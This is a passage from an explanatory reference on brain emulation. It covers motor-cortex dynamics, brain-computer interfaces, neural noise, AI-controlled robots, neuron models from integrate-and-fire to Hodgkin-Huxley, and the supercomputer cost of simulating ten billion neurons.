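where X is the activity of the population and M is a matrix that determines how that activity changes from one moment to the next. M is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions, with x and y as coordinates and ω as the speed of rotation, the equation becomes dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx. The change is always at right angles to the current position, so the point moves in a circle. Two coordinates and one speed then describe a pattern spread across every neuron in the recording.

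Specialists disagree about what the rotation means. Churchland's group saw it as a sign that the motor cortex generates the pattern that drives the muscles, much as a pendulum keeps swinging once released. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, showed that simulated neurons tuned to the hand's speed and direction could also produce rotations if they responded with different delays. In a further test, Churchland's kind of model did better than this one. *Neuronal travelling waves* offers another explanation, in which waves of activity pass across the cortex.

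The rotations also appear outside the areas that issue commands. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports them in a part of the monkey's cortex that receives sensation from the limbs. A purely rotational model fitted the activity there with an R² of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect fit, while a model free to use any matrix reached 0.66. The pattern could therefore come from a loop in which the brain continually compares the arm's position with its target, rather than from the motor cortex alone.

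Reaching also seems to be an easy case. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) found no such simple dynamics when monkeys grasped objects. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* (Lara, Cunningham and Churchland, 2018) found different patterns in two motor areas during the same reaches. So a compact description that works for one area as the hand approaches a cup might fail for a neighboring area, or when the fingers close.

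Each of the six dimensions is a weighted sum of the activity of all the recorded neurons, so the result does not mean that six neurons could replace them. The dimensions summarize what a working brain did but do not reproduce the mechanism that did it. A limited task also limits the variety of neural activity, so the motor cortex of a monkey that only ever reaches for a few targets is unlikely to use more dimensions.

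The same caution applies to brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain activity into commands for a machine. The usual approach relies on many neurons in the motor cortex having a preferred direction, the direction of movement for which they fire fastest. A neuron's firing rate is roughly f = b + m cos(θ − θ₀), where θ is the direction of the intended movement, θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its average rate and m is how strongly its rate varies with direction. Two different directions can give the same rate, so one neuron isn't enough to identify the direction, but a few dozen with different preferred directions are. A computer counts the spikes on each electrode over a few hundredths of a second, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to get a velocity. Researchers find the weights by recording activity while the person attempts or imagines known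 movements.

In 2002 Serruya and colleagues let monkeys control a cursor with the activity of 7 to 30 neurons. In 2012 Hochberg and colleagues described a woman, paralyzed by a stroke almost 15 years earlier, who used an array of 96 electrodes to steer a robot arm to a bottle of coffee, bring it to her mouth and drink through a straw. She succeeded in four of six attempts. An electrode may pick up several neurons or none, but the array probably picked up a few hundred neurons at most.

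Later systems are faster and don't use many more electrodes. Willett and colleagues (2021) used 192 electrodes to decode a paralyzed man's imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute. Willsey and colleagues (2025) reported that a paralyzed man could control three groups of virtual fingers independently, hitting 76 targets per minute, and use them to fly a simulated drone. Speech is also movement, and Card and colleagues (2024) used 256 electrodes to decode the attempted speech of a man with the muscle-wasting disease ALS, with 97.5 percent of words correct.

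The woman with the coffee was still using her whole brain, so these numbers don't show how few neurons a movement needs. Her brain recognized the bottle, decided to drink, watched the arm and corrected its course. The interface and the robot arm replaced her spinal cord, motor neurons and muscles, but not her cortex. The devices do show that the intended direction of a hand takes up very little information and that many neurons carry overlapping versions of it.

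### Why brains use more

Noise partly explains why so many neurons carry the signal when a hundred can reveal where the hand should go. A neuron rarely fires exactly the same number of spikes twice, even for the same movement, and averaging over several neurons reduces the variation.

Averaging soon stops helping, though, because neurons share some of their noise. Suppose that N neurons each have noise with variance s², and that r is the correlation between the noise of any two of them. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a term for every pair. There are N individual variances of s² and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each of which contributes rs². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average:

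s²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

As N grows, 1/N shrinks toward zero and the variance falls toward rs², but never below it. The table gives the variance as a multiple of s².

| Neurons averaged | Independent noise (r = 0) | Shared noise (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1009 |
| 10 billion | 0.0000000001 | 0.1000 |

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred neurons reduce the variance to 0.109s², already close to the lower limit of 0.1s². Using all the neurons in a pool of ten billion would reduce the typical error, the square root of the variance, by only about 4 percent more.

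A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for some neurons. In 1994, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome measured about 0.12 between neighboring cells in a visual area of monkeys, and concluded that pooling more than about a hundred neurons gained little. Ecker and colleagues found much lower values in 2010, around 0.01. That would lower the floor tenfold, but a thousand neurons would then come about as close to the new floor as a hundred do to the one in the table. The formula assumes a plain average, and a brain that gave its neurons different weights could cancel some of the shared noise. Even so, noise reduction is hard to accept as an explanation for using billions of neurons for one signal.

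Spare neurons also protect movements against cell death. Neurons die throughout life and most are never replaced, so a movement that depended on only a few would eventually be lost. The spare capacity can be large. Parkinson's disease kills the neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine, a neurotransmitter, but movement problems usually become obvious only after a person has lost a third or more of these neurons.

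Learning probably accounts for many more neurons. A person who learns to lift a paper cup without crushing it should not forget how to lift a mug. That is easier if the two tasks activate different combinations of neurons, because the brain can then change the connections that matter for one without changing those that matter for the other. A larger population of neurons offers more combinations, which is one common explanation for why the cerebellum has so many granule cells.

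The brain also has to be ready for movements it isn't making. The same hand ties shoelaces, types and catches a ball, and each of these skills uses a partly different set of neurons, which must be there even when the skill isn't in use. The size of the motor system therefore reflects everything the body can do, and counting all of its neurons toward one reach would overstate how many that reach needs.

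### Robots that move without a copy of a brain

Engineers can get a machine to reach for things without knowing how a brain does it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that controls robots. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order each car required. It succeeded 96 percent of the time and closed gaps in the trays on its own.

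The system uses one model to reason about camera images and instructions and keep track of the job, and another to generate commands for the arms and hands. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that each hand has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The robot learned from human demonstrations and from thousands of simulated attempts, which another Google model built from camera recordings of real scenes. In the laboratory it also served food with tongs, moved liquid with a pipette and tied a bow on a gift box.

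Both models are artificial neural networks, so their software units add up weighted inputs, loosely as neurons do. The weights came from training, and the connections were not copied from a brain. By the definitions in this reference, the robot is at most a simulation of a person who sorts brackets, and far from an emulation of one.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* notes that the models run on cloud servers, which delays the robot's responses, whereas a person's spinal cord makes the fastest corrections without involving the brain. Engineers can similarly shorten the delay by running a model on the robot itself. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a smaller model that does this and can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. The remaining 4 percent of failures may be harder to remove. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects it to be difficult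 to reach nearly error-free repetitive work.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too, although they weren't designed for movement. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had nine models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which played a toy piano and used an abacus, did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts.

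The models had the most trouble using the robot's hands. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. Similarly, the monkeys' motor cortex showed simple dynamics for reaching but not for grasping, though the reasons may be unrelated.

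The language models wrote code to direct the robot, but they also had help from a separate controller that kept it on its feet. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. A person's cortex has comparable support from the brainstem and spinal cord. Speed is another obstacle. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper but had to pause for seconds between movements.

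The bracket-sorting robot is evidence against the scale argument, because it reaches, grasps and corrects itself in a working factory without a simulation of ten billion neurons connected like a brain's. A defender of the argument could cite the laundry as evidence that machines still lack whatever billions of neurons provide, but in one test at least some of the clumsiness came from how the model was connected to its body. The company Robocurve had GPT-6.2 Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, then changed only the software between the model and the arms. Successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

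## How much of a single neuron has to be copied

Unlike a robot that sorts brackets, an emulation needs a model of the neuron, because it has to reproduce the causes and effects inside the brain. Its builders must decide how much of each cell's internal detail to include. Neuron models range from one or two equations per cell to thousands.

### A neuron without a shape

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest that produces spikes. It is a point neuron, and it treats the cell's membrane as a leaky store of electric charge. Incoming signals raise the voltage across the membrane, the charge leaks away, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold first. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this version in 2024 for a model of the whole fruit fly brain:

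τ<sub>m</sub> dv/dt = −(v − v<sub>rest</sub>) + g

τ<sub>s</sub> dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v<sub>rest</sub> is its voltage without input, and g is the input it is receiving, in millivolts. The constant τ<sub>m</sub> sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest, and τ<sub>s</sub> sets how quickly the input fades. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) lists a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 millivolts, a τ<sub>m</sub> of 20 milliseconds and a τ<sub>s</sub> of 5 milliseconds. Each arriving spike adds 0.275 millivolts to g for every excitatory synapse between the sending and receiving neurons.

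Suppose a neuron at rest receives one spike through 200 synapses. The input g jumps to 55 millivolts and starts to fade. After t milliseconds, the voltage has risen by 18.3(e<sup>−t/20</sup> − e<sup>−t/5</sup>) millivolts. The rise reaches the required 7 millivolts after about 4.3 milliseconds. The neuron then fires, its voltage returns to −52 millivolts, and further input has no effect for 2.2 milliseconds. Through 100 synapses, the same spike would raise the voltage only to about −47.7 millivolts. Two such inputs would make the neuron fire if they arrived together, but not if they arrived 30 milliseconds apart, because most of the first would have leaked away. By these equations, one spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) gives the same figure.

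The modeler adds the threshold and the reset by hand, so the equations don't explain why a neuron fires. The model also can't produce the bursts of spikes that many real neurons produce. Eugene Izhikevich's model adds a second variable for the neuron's recovery. By adjusting four parameters, a modeler can reproduce bursts and several other firing patterns, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that the model still doesn't represent what causes them.

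### Ion channels

Spikes come from ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the resulting currents in the giant axon of the squid, and in 1952 they published equations for them:

C dV/dt = I − g<sub>Na</sub>m³h(V − E<sub>Na</sub>) − g<sub>K</sub>n⁴(V − E<sub>K</sub>) − g<sub>L</sub>(V − E<sub>L</sub>)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the incoming current. The other three terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each g is the greatest conductance that current can have, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1. Sodium flows more easily as m rises, potassium flows more easily as n rises, and h falls as sodium channels shut down after opening. All three follow the same kind of equation,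 with x standing for m, h or n:

dx/dt = α<sub>x</sub>(V)(1 − x) − β<sub>x</sub>(V)x

A spike can start because the opening rate α and the closing rate β both depend on the voltage. In the resting squid axon, m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so m³h is less than 0.0001 and almost no sodium flows. A small rise in voltage increases m, which lets in sodium and raises the voltage further. If m reaches 0.9 while h is still 0.4, m³h is 0.29, several thousand times its resting value. Then h falls and n rises, and the outflow of potassium brings the voltage back down.

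The ion-channel terms therefore produce the threshold, the shape of the spike and the pause after it, so the modeler doesn't have to add them separately. A researcher can also lower a single conductance to predict what happens when a drug blocks one type of channel. Including these terms takes more computing and many more measurements. Neurons in the cortex have many types of channel that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations leave out, and each type needs its own term and values.

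### Branches with their own voltages

A neuron's voltage is not the same everywhere. A compartment model divides the cell into connected segments and gives each its own voltage:

C<sub>j</sub> dV<sub>j</sub>/dt = I<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>k</sub> g<sub>jk</sub>(V<sub>k</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>)

I<sub>j</sub> is the total current entering segment j through its synapses and ion channels. The sum adds the current from each neighboring segment k, which depends on the voltage difference between the two segments and on g<sub>jk</sub>, how easily current passes between them.

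The position of a synapse on the neuron matters, especially if the synapse uses NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. Magnesium ions block these receptors at rest, and the block lifts as the local voltage rises. Ten neighboring synapses that are active together can unblock one another's receptors and produce a large local response, while the same ten scattered over the cell might produce a much smaller one. A point neuron model, which leaves out the cell's shape, gives the same result in both cases.

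Some compartment models have thousands of segments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations. The number needed depends on what the model is used for. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a detailed model of rat cortex that researchers used to generate artificial electrode recordings to test spike-sorting software against a known answer. Electrodes outside a cell pick up currents from all along its branches, so simulating these recordings requires modeling the branches, even if predicting the cell's own spikes does not.

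### How complicated one cortical neuron is

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured what a neuron's branches add by finding how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate the neuron. They started with an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) predicted its spikes almost perfectly at millisecond precision.

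The researchers then used a detailed compartment model of a large pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, from layer 5 of the rat cortex. They fed the model random input through synapses all over its branches, recorded its voltage and spikes, and trained networks on the results. A good match required seven layers of 128 units each, which explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, one hidden layer of 128 units did about as well. A single hidden unit, which had been enough to imitate the integrate-and-fire neuron, still failed, so the receptors accounted for most of the difficulty but not all of it.

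The network's depth is an upper limit because, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, their training may have missed a smaller network that would also work. They also imitated a model of a cell receiving random input, not a living cell in a working brain. Matching one cell's output also doesn't show how much of that output the rest of the brain uses.

Nautilus went further, suggesting that many of "the brain's 10 billion neurons" might be better thought of as deep networks. That may be reasonable for large pyramidal cells. Models of human pyramidal cells seem even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared a human cell from layers 2 and 3 with its rat counterpart, and networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less well. But most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which typically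 have only about four short dendrites, so multiplying the result for a pyramidal cell by 86 billion would make the brain look far more complicated than this evidence supports.

The study's trained network has no ion channels, membrane or branches, yet it predicts the spikes of a model that has all three, and it runs several orders of magnitude faster. An engineer who needs only the spikes can therefore leave out much of the biology, provided somebody has first worked out what the whole cell does.

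### Calcium spikes in human dendrites

Researchers can study dendrites in living human cells without relying on a modeler's assumptions. For *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues used tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumors. They placed one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in a dendrite, and injected current.

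They found a kind of spike, carried by calcium, that started in the dendrite. It was tallest when the current was just strong enough to trigger it and shrank as the current increased, whereas an ordinary spike has about the same height however strong the current. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents didn't. The dendritic spikes triggered spikes in the cell body in 17 of 37 cells. Of the 12 cells suitable for the comparison, only 4 produced fewer spikes at the cell body when the current into the dendrite was stronger.

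A dendrite of this kind could compute "exclusive or", which means responding to input X or input Y but not to both. A simple threshold unit, which fires when w<sub>X</sub>X + w<sub>Y</sub>Y exceeds a threshold θ, can't do this. Here X and Y are 1 if the input is active and 0 if it isn't. The unit must not fire without input, so θ can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w<sub>X</sub> and w<sub>Y</sub> must each exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds θ too, so the unit wrongly fires for both inputs together.

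Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the "exclusive or" computation in a compartment model, with 25 synapses for each input. Their recordings established the unusual spikes, but nobody observed a neuron in a living person using them to tell real inputs apart. ECN Berlin quotes the co-author Matthew Larkum as saying that information is missing on how the dendrites operate "when the whole brain is active". Even if dendrites do compute "exclusive or" in everyday life, this would not prevent copying them, because a few point neurons in two layers can compute it too, though the copy would need more units than the brain has neurons.

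### What most models leave out

Synapses have a range of models of their own. The simplest gives each synapse a fixed weight, so that every spike has the same effect. Real synapses change within a fraction of a second. If each spike uses up half of a synapse's available neurotransmitter, three spikes in quick succession have effects of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the synapse then recovers. Lasting changes underlie learning. A common rule for them depends on timing: if the sending neuron fires a time Δt before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by

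Δw = Ae<sup>−Δt/τ</sup>,

where A is the largest possible change and τ is often around 20 milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds then gives 61 percent of the largest change, and a gap of 60 milliseconds gives 5 percent. If the receiving neuron fires first, the synapse weakens. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this basic rule misses effects that depend on how often the neurons fire.

Large models often leave out plasticity, the ability of synapses to change. *CerebroSim* (2026), a simulation with 86 billion neurons, omits it because too little is known to set its parameters across a whole brain. Such a model can simulate a brain at rest but can't learn to pick up a new cup. Asis let 18,674 connections in the fly model change and paired an odor with simulated punishment 30 times. The odor response of neurons that promote approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, but it barely changed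 when the learning rule was switched off.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how readily whole groups of neurons fire and how strongly their synapses act. Eve Marder and others have shown that the same small stomach-controlling circuit in crabs and lobsters produces different rhythms depending on which neuromodulators are present, so even a perfect map of the circuit's connections would not be enough to predict its rhythm.

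Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release, act more slowly. There are hundreds of kinds, and their effects can last because the body has no dedicated mechanism for clearing them away. Zanichelli and colleagues cite many behavioral defects in worms that lack particular neuropeptides.

The brain's other cells include glia, which supply neurons with energy and remove neurotransmitters. They may also do some of the computing. In 2019 Mu and colleagues studied young zebrafish in a virtual environment where trying to swim didn't move them forward. Activity built up in the glia until the fish gave up. When the researchers disabled those glia, the fish kept trying for longer.

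Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, are easy to model because the current through one is proportional to the difference between the two cells' voltages. But they are hard to see in many of the microscope images used to make connectomes. In the fly model, 44 neurons that process odors should excite others partly through gap junctions, but the model had only chemical synapses. When Asis tested eight odor channels, every pair activated nearly the same neurons, with an average overlap of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Asis reversed the effect of the 44 neurons, which cut the overlap to 0.06 but left too few cells active at the next stage. To compensate, Asis multiplied another set of connections by eight. Multiplying them by six instead of eight roughly halved what the model learned.

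The experiment reversed an effect rather than adding gap junctions, so it doesn't prove that the missing junctions caused the problem. But it does show that a lot can depend on how 44 out of 139,000 neurons are treated.

### Whether the brain's noise hides the missing detail

In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) argue that wiring alone can't determine what a circuit does. Synapses that look alike can behave differently, and their strength depends on which molecules they contain and how those molecules are arranged. They propose training a program to predict the properties of each synapse and neuron from images that show the molecules as well as the wiring. Those images would still be snapshots of dead tissue, so they might not reveal the state that neuromodulators had put the brain in.

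The opposing view is that an emulation can ignore any detail whose effect is smaller than the brain's own noise, because the brain can't depend on such a detail. Synapses are one source of this noise, and at many of them more than half of the arriving spikes release no neurotransmitter. Suppose a neuron's noise has a standard deviation of σ, and simplifying the model adds random errors a tenth as large. The combined standard deviation is √(σ² + 0.01σ²), or about 1.005σ, an increase too small to notice.

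But a simplified model can also make the same error in every cell. Leaving out an ion channel might make every neuron of one type slightly too excitable, by 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one neuron's noise. This error is hard to see in a single neuron but may be obvious in a population, because averaging over 10,000 neurons with independent noise reduces the noise to 0.01σ, a tenth of the error, and leaves the error unchanged. The problem is less serious when neurons share some of their noise, because averaging can't remove the shared part. At a correlation of 0.01, about 0.1σ of noise remains, as much as the error.

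Kording and colleagues note that artificial networks still work when engineers store their weights with much less precision, but say it is unknown whether brains can tolerate a similar loss. Shiu's fly model provides some evidence that they can. Its one free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, and its results held up when that strength changed by 30 percent.

Small disturbances can also grow. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues reported that one extra spike in a rat's cortex caused about 28 extra spikes among the neurons that received it. They concluded that the cortex probably relies more on firing rates than on the exact timing of spikes. If so, even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original spike for spike. A fair test would require only that the copy differ from the original no more than the original differs from itself when the same situation is repeated.

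The noise argument is most convincing for leaving out very fine detail, such as the position of each ion, but it is a weak reason to leave out dopamine or learning, whose effects are large and can last for minutes or years.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) makes a different case for simple models. It argues that once we know the brain is a neural network, few other biological details limit which algorithms it could use. That may well be true, but an emulation needs more than the right algorithm, since two people can add numbers in the same way and have different memories.

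### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Zanichelli and colleagues call the necessary level of detail an empirical question. They recommend starting with worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, in which researchers could record the activity, map the wiring and identify the molecules in the same individual. With those data, researchers could settle the question by building several models of one nervous system that differ only in what they include, such as point neurons, compartments, gap junctions or neuropeptides. They would fit all the models to the same recordings, then use them to predict the effects of changes not in those recordings, such as silencing a neuron or adding a drug. If a model without neuropeptides predicted these effects as accurately as the animal's own variability allowed, an emulation of that nervous system could leave neuropeptides out.

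The new conditions are essential because models with many parameters can fit old data for the wrong reasons. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit and found that very different parameter values could produce nearly the same rhythm. A modeler who saw only the rhythm couldn't tell which version was right, but blocking a channel might make the versions behave differently.

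The comparisons made so far fall short of this. Billeh and colleagues (2020) built two versions of part of a mouse's visual cortex with identical wiring, one with point neurons and one with detailed compartment models. The two versions reproduced the spread of firing rates about equally well. This result is encouraging for point neurons, but the researchers had tuned both versions to experimental data, and matching firing rates is an easy test.

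Results for the worm *C. elegans* suggest the opposite. In *BrainFuse* (2026), a network of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons fitted recordings from a circuit for sensing and movement with a smaller error than the alternative. But the network between the sensory neurons and the command neurons was a generic layered one, not a copy of the worm's wiring. The recordings also came from calcium imaging, which is slower than the activity it measures. The better fit could come from the units being more flexible rather than more realistic.

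Kording and colleagues suggest the retina as a first test, because researchers can control the light going in, record the spikes coming out and identify most of the cell types. They write that the program fails if detailed images can't predict the retina's behavior. They also propose testing whether molecular data improve predictions for the worm *C. elegans* beyond those made from its connectome alone. The main obstacle is that hardly anyone has measured structure, molecules and responses together in the same tissue. Success in a worm or a retina also might not apply to the human cortex, where cells of the same type vary more and can compensate for one another.

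## What it costs to run billions of neurons on a machine

Nobody knows yet how detailed the neurons in an emulation have to be, but engineers can work out how much computing power each level of detail would take. Ten billion fairly simple neurons would need only about 2 percent of the largest supercomputer's memory and arithmetic capacity, though moving the data around quickly enough is harder.

### One step of a simulation

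Programs that simulate spiking neurons usually advance in small steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a common choice, one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. Engineers spread the neurons over many processors, and Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide the work into four phases that repeat until the simulation ends:

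1. Update: each processor solves the equations of its own neurons for the next step and notes which ones fire.
2. Collect: it packs the identity numbers of those neurons into a short list.
3. Communicate: the processors exchange their lists.
4. Deliver: each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron on the lists it received. It adds the strength of each synapse to the input of the target neuron, in a slot that matches the connection's delay.

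The processors can sometimes run several steps before exchanging lists. If the shortest delay in the network is 1 millisecond, no spike can affect another neuron sooner than that, so each processor can run ten steps of 0.1 millisecond on its own.

A network that learns has to change its synapses as well. Under a rule based on spike timing, the program must record when each neuron last fired. Programs usually store synapses by the neuron that sends the signal, so when a neuron fires, the program must search for all the synapses that lead into it. Most of the work that learning adds is therefore searching through memory, with little extra arithmetic.

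Suppose 1,000 chips simulate ten billion point neurons in real time, and each neuron has 1,000 outgoing synapses and fires once a second on average. In each 0.1-millisecond step, a million neurons fire and a billion synapses deliver a signal.

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so updating all ten billion takes 40 to 400 trillion operations per second. A single AI chip from 2023 can do about a thousand trillion per second at low precision.

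Delivering signals takes even fewer operations, about 10 trillion additions per second, but almost every addition involves a different, unpredictable place in memory. Each chip has to deliver a million signals in 100 microseconds. Fetching one item from the chip's main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, so a million fetches, one after another, would take a tenth of a second, which is 1,000 times too long. To keep up, the chip must have about 1,000 fetches under way at once.

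If two parts of a processor working in parallel read the same neuron's input, each add a signal and write the result back, one of the signals is lost. *CerebroSim*, the simulation with 86 billion neurons, avoids this by giving each part its own set of neurons, which no other part may change.

The amount of traffic between chips depends on where the synapses lead. If each neuron's 1,000 synapses went to random places, they would reach an average of 1,000 × (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>), or about 632, of the 1,000 chips. The machine would have to send almost every spike to most of its chips. Real brains have many short connections, so engineers can reduce this traffic by putting neighboring neurons on the same chip.

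### An estimate for ten billion neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron requires between 0.3 million operations per second and 15 kilobytes of memory for a point neuron, and 4 million operations per second and 30 kilobytes for a neuron with five compartments. Multiplying these figures by ten billion, the number of neurons in the scale argument, gives the total requirements.

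The natural comparison is LineShine, a Chinese machine that became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026. The ten leading machines have not changed since then, according to the latest TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its measured speed as 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or about 2,200 petaFLOP/s. One petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second. LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each a small computer with 576 gigabytes of memory.

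| | Per neuron | Ten billion neurons | LineShine | Share of LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.3–4 million operations per second | 3–40 petaFLOP/s | 2,198 petaFLOP/s | 0.1–1.8% |
| Memory | 15–30 kilobytes | 150–300 terabytes | about 13,000 terabytes | 1.1–2.3% |

Graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations in parallel, are another option. A large one has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the network would take about 520 to 1,040 of them, although doing the arithmetic alone would take at most about 40.

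This estimate assumes that human neurons need as much hardware to simulate as mouse neurons. That is reasonable if the ten billion are a cross-section of the brain, because the cerebellum holds a similar share of the neurons in both species, about three-quarters in mice and four-fifths in people. A group drawn only from the cortex could need more. A 2001 estimate put the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, at 164 trillion synapses, or about 10,000 per neuron. If the target, strength and delay of each synapse take 4 bytes each, ten billion neurons would need 120 kilobytes apiece and 1,200 terabytes in total, still only 9 percent of LineShine's memory. Other evidence suggests that less would be needed. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study in which neurons in the macaque's cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those of mice.

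The operation count also seems to assume that the machine updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating each neuron's 1,000 synapses 10,000 times a second would take at least 10 million operations per second per neuron, which is above the top of the range. Ten billion neurons would then need at least 100 petaFLOP/s.

The estimate covers running a finished network. It excludes the computation needed to fit the model to data, which nobody can yet estimate reliably. The models also omit neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses. The estimate counts only the computation needed to solve the equations, so it assumes that the chips never wait for data.

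The memory figure has some independent support. *CerebroSim* needs at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes to hold its 86 billion neurons. Together, those nodes have about 2,650 terabytes of memory, or 31 kilobytes per neuron, which is close to the top of the mouse range.

### Why estimates for a whole brain differ so much

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom put the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second. The highest figure is a thousand trillion times the lowest, mainly because the estimates cover models with very different amounts of detail.

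The figure for a network of spiking neurons is easy to reproduce. With 86 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron, 10,000 steps per second and one operation per synapse per step, the total is about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. A finer model needs more computation because it tracks more variables, such as the voltage in every branch or the amount of each chemical in every part of the cell. It may also need shorter steps, because small, fast processes can change a great deal in 0.1 milliseconds.

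The table lists the lowest and highest figures in the range and three intermediate figures that AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes from the roadmap. The last column shows each figure divided by LineShine's measured speed.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second of brain activity | Computing time on LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | under a millisecond |
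| Spikes and synapses | 10<sup>18</sup> | half a second |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10<sup>22</sup> | 76 minutes |
| Chemicals inside the cells | 10<sup>25</sup> | 53 days |
| Where protein complexes are inside the cells | 10<sup>30</sup> | 14,000 years |

The slowdown is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of activity. For the third row it is about 4,500. The machine would still run the model at that speed, but watching the model learn a skill would be impractical.

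The range for storage is almost as wide, from 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits. The lower figure is 625 terabytes, which would fit in LineShine's memory about 20 times over. The higher is almost 90,000 times the world's digital storage capacity, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at about 16 zettabytes (16 billion terabytes) in 2025. If matching a brain meant tracking its protein complexes, the scale argument would therefore hold, at least for now. But the number of neurons would hardly matter, because even a millionth of a brain would be too much to run in real time.

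### Why memory and communication set the limit

A supercomputer's headline speed comes from a test called HPL, in which the machine solves a huge set of equations where almost every number interacts with every other. This suits the machine well because it can fetch a block of numbers and use each one many times. Another test, HPCG, uses equations in which most of the numbers are zero, so the machine spends more of its time fetching data. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists El Capitan, then the fastest machine, at 1,809 petaFLOP/s on HPL and 17.41 on HPCG, less than 1 percent as much.

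Brain simulations resemble the harder test. *CerebroSim* sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s on nodes with a combined theoretical peak of about 2,200, or 1.1 percent. If a ten-billion-neuron model also ran at about 1 percent of LineShine's speed, it would get about 22 petaFLOP/s, and it needs 3 to 40. That would be fast enough to run point neurons in real time but perhaps too slow for five-compartment neurons. Detailed neurons require more arithmetic for each item of data fetched, though, so they would probably use the machine more efficiently.

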